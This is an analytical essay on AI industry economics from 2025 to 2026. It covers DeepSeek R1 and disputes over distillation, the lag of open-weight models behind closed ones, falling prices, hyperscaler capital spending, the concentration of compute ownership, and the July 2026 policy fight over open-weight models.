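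He also argued that training models to reason was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so it was "temporarily the case that several companies can produce good reasoning models". He expected this to end quickly once the leading companies were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on this training.

### Whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI

In January 2025, the media reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. Patel and colleagues thought so too. If DeepSeek needed a stronger model to copy in order to build R1, it would depend on OpenAI or another leading developer to pay for each new advance.

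According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the *Nature* paper's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's training data came from the web and so included some AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, could not rule out copying. But other labs had repeated the method, and he thought their results showed that the method worked well enough without OpenAI's answers.

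R1 itself was easy to copy. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced with a version of R1, and reported that the two largest matched OpenAI's smaller o1-mini. The Berkeley researchers had found in 2023 that broad imitation of ChatGPT passed on its style but not its knowledge. DeepSeek used stronger base models, and its examples showed how to work through a problem step by step. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning steps, perhaps to prevent this kind of copying.

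### Why free weights could push prices down

R1 revived the claim that models were becoming interchangeable. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead told Fortune that the leading companies had "momentary advantages" but no "durable moats". William Falcon, whose company Lightning AI sells tools to AI developers, could imagine businesses no longer using OpenAI at scale. Nusca reported that Vaibhav Srivastav of Hugging Face disagreed that OpenAI and Anthropic were in deep trouble, because he thought the real moat was in applications.

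In the terms of the average-cost formula, a company that downloads free weights pays none of the fixed cost *F*. Rival hosts can therefore undercut one another until the price *p* is close to the running cost *c*, and the developer of a closed model has to follow if its customers think that the free one is just as good. A developer recovers *F* only after selling

*q* = *F* / (*p* − *c*)

units. If DeepSeek earned 20 cents above its running cost on every million output tokens, it would recover the $5.9 million after selling about 29 trillion tokens. If research and failed experiments had cost $500 million, it would have to sell 2,500 trillion. With no margin at all, it could never recover either sum.

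OpenAI's profit margin on o1 left competitors a lot of room to charge less. Epoch AI attributed most of the price difference between o1 and R1 to OpenAI's large markup and DeepSeek's very small one, and Patel and colleagues thought that DeepSeek was selling at cost to gain market share.

But the argument holds only if the competing models are equally good, customers can switch easily, and someone keeps releasing new weights for free.

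### The quality gap in 2026

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has figures on all of this up to 1 September 2026. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, campaigns for open technology, but much of the report's data comes from other organisations, and the report also lists the areas where closed models lead.

Mozilla cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. Mozilla's own estimate is 4.4 months, based on data from METR, a research organisation that measures the tasks AI models can complete by how long they would take a person. For closed models, that task length doubled about every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can.

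The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked closed models in the top four places on its general index and open-weight models in the next four. The best open-weight model was three points behind the leader.

The gap varies with the type of work. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, Mozilla's main example of a strong open-weight model. It ranked first in a blind comparison of website code and scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. On a harder software engineering test, it scored 81.2, against 86.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

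In professional knowledge work, Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of K3, which by the standard formula means it would win about 63% of their comparisons. Open-weight models also did much worse with very long documents. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41% on a test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%. Mozilla warns that the models' developers ran most of the tests in its comparison of different types of work.

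Amodei's forecast has not held up well. More than a year and a half after R1, several companies could still build good reasoning models, and some were releasing them for free. The forecast was more accurate about the very best models, which are still closed.

The four-month lag is also an average, since the gap widens whenever a closed model comes out and narrows with the next open one. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) noted in mid-October that people in the industry were asking what had happened to Moonshot and Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, since their summer releases. The September figures may therefore understate the gap later in the autumn.

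### Prices and switching

Mozilla found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. This is strong evidence that no company can keep charging a high price for the same quality. It doesn't show how much of the fall came from competition, because better chips and software also made models cheaper to run.

At the frontier, however, the discount on open-weight models has shrunk. In January 2025 R1 cost less than 4% as much as o1. By September 2026 the best open-weight model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one, though Mozilla also lists an open-weight model that cost 30% as much as Fable 5 and scored only two points lower. Businesses can still save money with open weights, but a 40% discount gives them much less reason to accept a weaker model than a 96% discount did.

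On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Mozilla calls this the first list-price rise for an open-weight model. If other hosts could have run the same weights profitably at the old price, DeepSeek would have risked losing customers to them. The increase fits the suspicion that its earlier prices barely covered its costs, although a chip shortage could also explain it.

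The best evidence for easy switching comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many models through one connection. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests that month, after Google had been first for 51 weeks. But OpenRouter's figures exclude people using ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Its customers are also probably more sensitive to price than most, because they have chosen a service designed for switching.

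In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to be used in a finished product or service. Developers most often named the cost of computing as an obstacle (27%), while 17% said the models were not good enough. Even when the weights are free, running a model takes chips and engineers, so a company without them may find it easier to buy a closed model.

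### Meta and the supply of free models

Even if quality and switching were no problem, someone would still have to pay to develop the next free model. In 2023 Sernau expected Meta to lead the open-source community, but by 2026 Chinese developers had taken that position. In August Meta released a new open-weight model, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower US barriers to open models so they could compete with Chinese ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

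Meta then split its strategy between closed and open models. On 12 October it launched a new family of models that it said could compete at the frontier, Fried reported in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The top model, Muse Wonder, is closed. Three days later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, called it "the most capable US open-weight model to date", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026).

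Lambert agreed that it was the strongest American open model by a wide margin, but still behind the best Chinese ones. Excluding it and Beam, a model from the American start-up Reflection, he counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models better than anything comparable from the West.

In *Edition 15*, the analyst Patience (2026) pointed out that Meta makes no money directly from either of its new models and has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell Muse Wonder through. He also argued that open-weight models can limit what other companies charge without winning much of the market, because customers can always threaten to use one. This more modest version of the commodity argument fits the evidence better. Open models limit prices more for work they do well, such as building websites, than for professional work.

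It also lasts only as long as new open models keep coming. Nobody can take back weights that others have downloaded, but an open model soon falls behind. If no new open models came out for a year and closed models kept improving at the rate Mozilla measured, closed models could by then handle tasks about 4.5 times as long as at the start.

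## 2025 and 2026: attention moves to compute and capital spending

The largest chip buyers roughly tripled their capital spending after R1, though the investors who sold Nvidia's shares at the time seem to have feared that AI would need fewer chips. Capital spending, or capex, is the money a company puts into long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% of their spending in the whole of 2024, which must therefore have been about $250 billion. Their latest forecasts for 2026 total $720 billion to $740 billion.

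| Company | 2025 ($ billion) | January forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | More than 110 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | About 90 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | About 110 | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 72 | 115–135 | 135–145 |

The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI, which gives no total for Amazon but ranks it first. Alphabet spent only $52.5 billion in 2024, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025). The spending also covers things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Amazon's cloud business accounted for about 65% of its capital spending in the third quarter.

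Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, but their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capex, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The chips also wear out or become obsolete. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, so a company that leads in computing power has to keep paying for replacements to keep its lead.

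### Why cheaper AI can need more chips

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found new uses for cheaper power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applied this "Jevons paradox" to AI in a post on X in late January 2025, while DeepSeek was alarming investors. He predicted that AI would become "a commodity we just can't get enough of". Microsoft rents out computing power, so this forecast was reassuring for its shareholders. The forecast was also consistent with models becoming interchangeable while demand for chips kept growing.

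The paradox depends on how strongly customers respond to price. Suppose that a task needs 1/*k* as much computing as before and its price falls in proportion. If the number of tasks grows by a factor of *k* to the power *e*, where *e* is the price elasticity of demand, total computing changes by a factor of

*k*^(*e* − 1)

If each task needs a fifth of the computing and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, customers run about 11 times as many tasks and total computing more than doubles. If the elasticity is 0.5, total computing falls by more than half.

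The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the quality-adjusted price of language models fell nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, yet the hourly rent for chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, so demand must have grown faster than supply.

Nadella was therefore right that demand would rise, but these figures don't prove that low prices were the cause. Models also improved, and customers began to use agents, which carry out long tasks and consume far more tokens than chatbots, so some of that demand would have come without any price cut.

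### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that five hyperscalers (the four companies above and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter and Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

No public register of chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates how many have been sold by dividing chip companies' revenue by average prices. It converts each type of chip into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 by comparing their top speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts have estimated each one's share. To divide Nvidia's chips among owners, Epoch AI adjusts those estimates to fit Nvidia's disclosures and the buyers' capital spending.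 For example, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales from 11% to 13% because the lower figure implied that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its fast-growing budget on Nvidia chips. It assigns the chips that Google and Amazon design to those companies.

Epoch AI's method doesn't count chips smuggled into China, and it compares chips by their top speed, which isn't their speed in real work. It also relies on a single outside estimate for Oracle's 2024 purchases. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's own chips ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100 equivalents, but that range changes the five companies' combined share by only about two percentage points. Errors in dividing Nvidia's chips among companies could matter more, because Nvidia's chips make up most of the total.

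Every hyperscaler on the list except Meta rents many of its chips to others, so chip ownership doesn't show who uses the compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The total is probably still less than half when Elon Musk's xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta are included. The rest goes to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and systems such as those that choose social media posts and ads.

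Epoch AI calls its estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity more tentative than its usual work. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres have 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic has a million or more, based partly on an internal memo by OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. The world total is also uncertain because it depends on how long chips take to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100 equivalents were running, and the two labs had about 17% of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running, and the labs' share was about 23%. Neither share includes the computing that cloud companies use to run the two labs' models for their own customers, which might add a quarter to each lab's total.

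xAI shows that owning chips does not guarantee enough demand for them. In 2026 it agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one to Anthropic, for up to $15 billion a year.

### How two labs could come to use most of it

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's was probably growing faster still. Epoch AI's illustration supposes that the two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. After *t* years their share is

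20% × (4/3)^*t*

It doubles in about 2.4 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5.

| Years | World compute (start = 1) | Two labs' share | Everyone else's compute (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 27% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 9 | 36% | 7.3 |
| 3 | 27 | 47% | 18 |
| 4 | 81 | 63% | 37 |
| 5 | 243 | 84% | 48 |

The last column shows that even in this scenario, everyone else ends up with 48 times as much computing power as at the start. They could train much better models than today's but would have less and less chance of matching the two leaders.

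The formula must fail in the sixth year, when the share would pass 100%, and money would probably run short before then. Epoch AI expects AI capex to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Hyperscalers' capex has been growing about 70% a year. At that rate, annual spending would reach $14 trillion after five more years, more than a tenth of current world output. Epoch AI thinks 70% growth supports only a doubling or tripling of computing capacity each year. Once the labs are using most of the chips, they cannot grow faster than the chip industry. To keep quadrupling, they would then need total capex to more than double every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

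Google and Meta also want the chips for their own models, as do the companies that run open-weight models. OpenAI's internal forecast already implies slower growth. If the "low double-digit" gigawatts it forecasts for 2027 means 12, OpenAI's electrical capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year through 2027, after tripling in each of the previous two years.

### What the labs earn and spend

*资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (心怡, 2026), a commentary published in late July 2026 on the Chinese news site iFeng, put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue at more than $60 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Annual recurring revenue projects current sales over a full year. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's spending on computing would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so much of that money goes to the owners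 of data centres.

OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $25 billion in February 2026, according to 心怡. It had about 900 million weekly users, but only about 59 million of them paid. OpenAI forecast internally that it would use up about $218 billion in cash from 2026 to 2029 and would not have positive cash flow before 2030. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

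The market looks far more concentrated by revenue than by model quality. 心怡 put the annual recurring revenue of Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, at about $300 million, so Anthropic was earning more than 200 times as much. That income helps Anthropic reserve chips in advance. In April 2026 alone, it signed contracts for Amazon and Google to supply several more gigawatts of capacity over a number of years, and began renting from the cloud company CoreWeave. A smaller developer could not sign such contracts, which also leave less capacity for rivals.

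The same contracts make Anthropic fragile, because they suit a company whose sales keep growing fast. Its annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that Epoch AI considers almost certainly unsustainable. A strong free model could slow Anthropic's growth without reducing what it has already agreed to pay. OpenAI is vulnerable because it needs investors or lenders to cover several more years of heavy spending, and they may lose patience if free models force it to cut prices.

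心怡 argues that switching costs protect Anthropic, because its customers spend on average five times as much as they did a year earlier. But they may be spending more simply because they like the product. The test will be whether they stay when a cheaper model does the same work equally well.

### Who profits when weights are free

Vox's *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) explains that investors had valued OpenAI and Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion each, despite their enormous costs, because they expected those costs to keep competitors out. Cheap Chinese models weaken that expectation, and some of the money could go to whoever owns the hardware instead. Vox disclosed that its parent company has a partnership agreement with OpenAI.

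Models and the chips that run them are complements. Customers need both, so when one becomes cheaper, demand for the other tends to rise. The most capable version of Kimi K3 is free to download, but running it takes Nvidia chips worth several million dollars, according to Semafor. Moonshot had too few chips itself and stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled the model. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that a developer who publishes a model's weights can "unlock all that extra compute capacity" other companies have built.

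The labs already pay much of their revenue to hardware owners. 心怡 cites a report that OpenAI's gross margin was 33% in 2025, so about $67 of every $100 in revenue went to the direct costs of serving users, largely computing. If customers switched to free weights, hardware owners could compete for the other $33. But a lab also needs that money to train its next model, which uses chips too.

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which sells closed models, argued on X on 17 July 2026 that open-weight models "deter further AI capex" (post copied in full in onusoz, 2026). He added that a world dominated by open-weight models would probably end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service.

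Stout (2026) replied in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that Linux, a free operating system, does much of what Windows does, yet became the foundation for Android and much of the cloud business. Companies kept investing, but in other layers. Stout added that Ball could not claim both that frontier models remain valuable and that free ones will destroy the incentive to build them.

A superior model's value can be large but brief. A lab might sell one for four months and still not recover its training costs before a free model catches up. Stout's example of Linux shows that free software can support huge investment, but Linux improves through many small contributions, while a new frontier model needs one very expensive training run. The example doesn't show who would pay for that run. Chip and cloud companies have a motive to do so, since free models bring them customers.

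The spending figures so far support Stout's position. Capex rose sharply in the year after R1, and in the quarter when Moonshot released K3's weights it was 22% higher than in the previous quarter. However, companies order chips and buildings long in advance, and nobody knows how much they would have spent without open models. The gains have also been uneven among hardware owners. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 75% in the year to January 2026, while three of the four big spenders now have negative free cash flow.

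### The July 2026 dispute

This argument became a political fight over Moonshot's Kimi K3. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building the model by distillation, that is, by training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot had already denied copying and credited its own architecture. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models.

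OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Once a developer publishes weights, it can't withdraw them or prevent misuse. Restrictions on these models would also remove competitors. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned that large companies could use safety rules to entrench themselves.

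On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by 25 companies. It argued that open weights lower costs, prevent lock-in and stop a few providers from controlling the technology. It also asked the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, which would presumably mean buying more chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* said that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, which is true only of their own models, because Microsoft, one of the 25, resells OpenAI's.

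Nvidia has a further reason to support free models. Forlini (2026) noted in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI and Anthropic are major users of Nvidia's chips but are trying to depend on it less, partly by designing their own. Companies that run open models could replace them as customers. The software company Replit, which also signed, buys models from other companies and welcomed the "price pressure" from China.

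OpenAI signed within a day. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including Google and Amazon, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI publishes some open models, and it could support open weights in general while still asking for rules on the most capable models.

Anthropic did not sign. In a statement on 27 July, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, which would protect American companies from competition without stopping criminals or foreign armies. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two measures would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Amodei agreed that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", but doubted the signatories'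 claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

The computer scientist Yoav Artzi complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest on all sides had kept the discussion shallow.

### Contested models and concentrated inputs

The OECD, which sells neither models nor chips, reaches different conclusions for different layers. It counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Over three years, the number offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight, and a model usually kept that position for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic" because entry costs so much. Its count gives a developer with few customers the same weight as OpenAI or Anthropic, so it measures competition to build good models better than competition for revenue.

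The OECD cites figures from 2023 in which Nvidia has 90% of the market for graphics chips and three companies have 74% of the cloud market. These figures are old, and the Nvidia figure leaves out custom chips such as Google's. More recent data suggest that no single cloud company dominates. Amazon, the largest, earned $46 billion of the $168 billion that businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about 27% (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*).

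The OECD worries most about companies that operate in several layers of the AI industry, because they can favour their own products even while model prices fall. Google, the clearest example, designs chips, owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, develops frontier models and rents computing power to Anthropic. During a shortage, it has to decide how much of that capacity to rent to a competitor.
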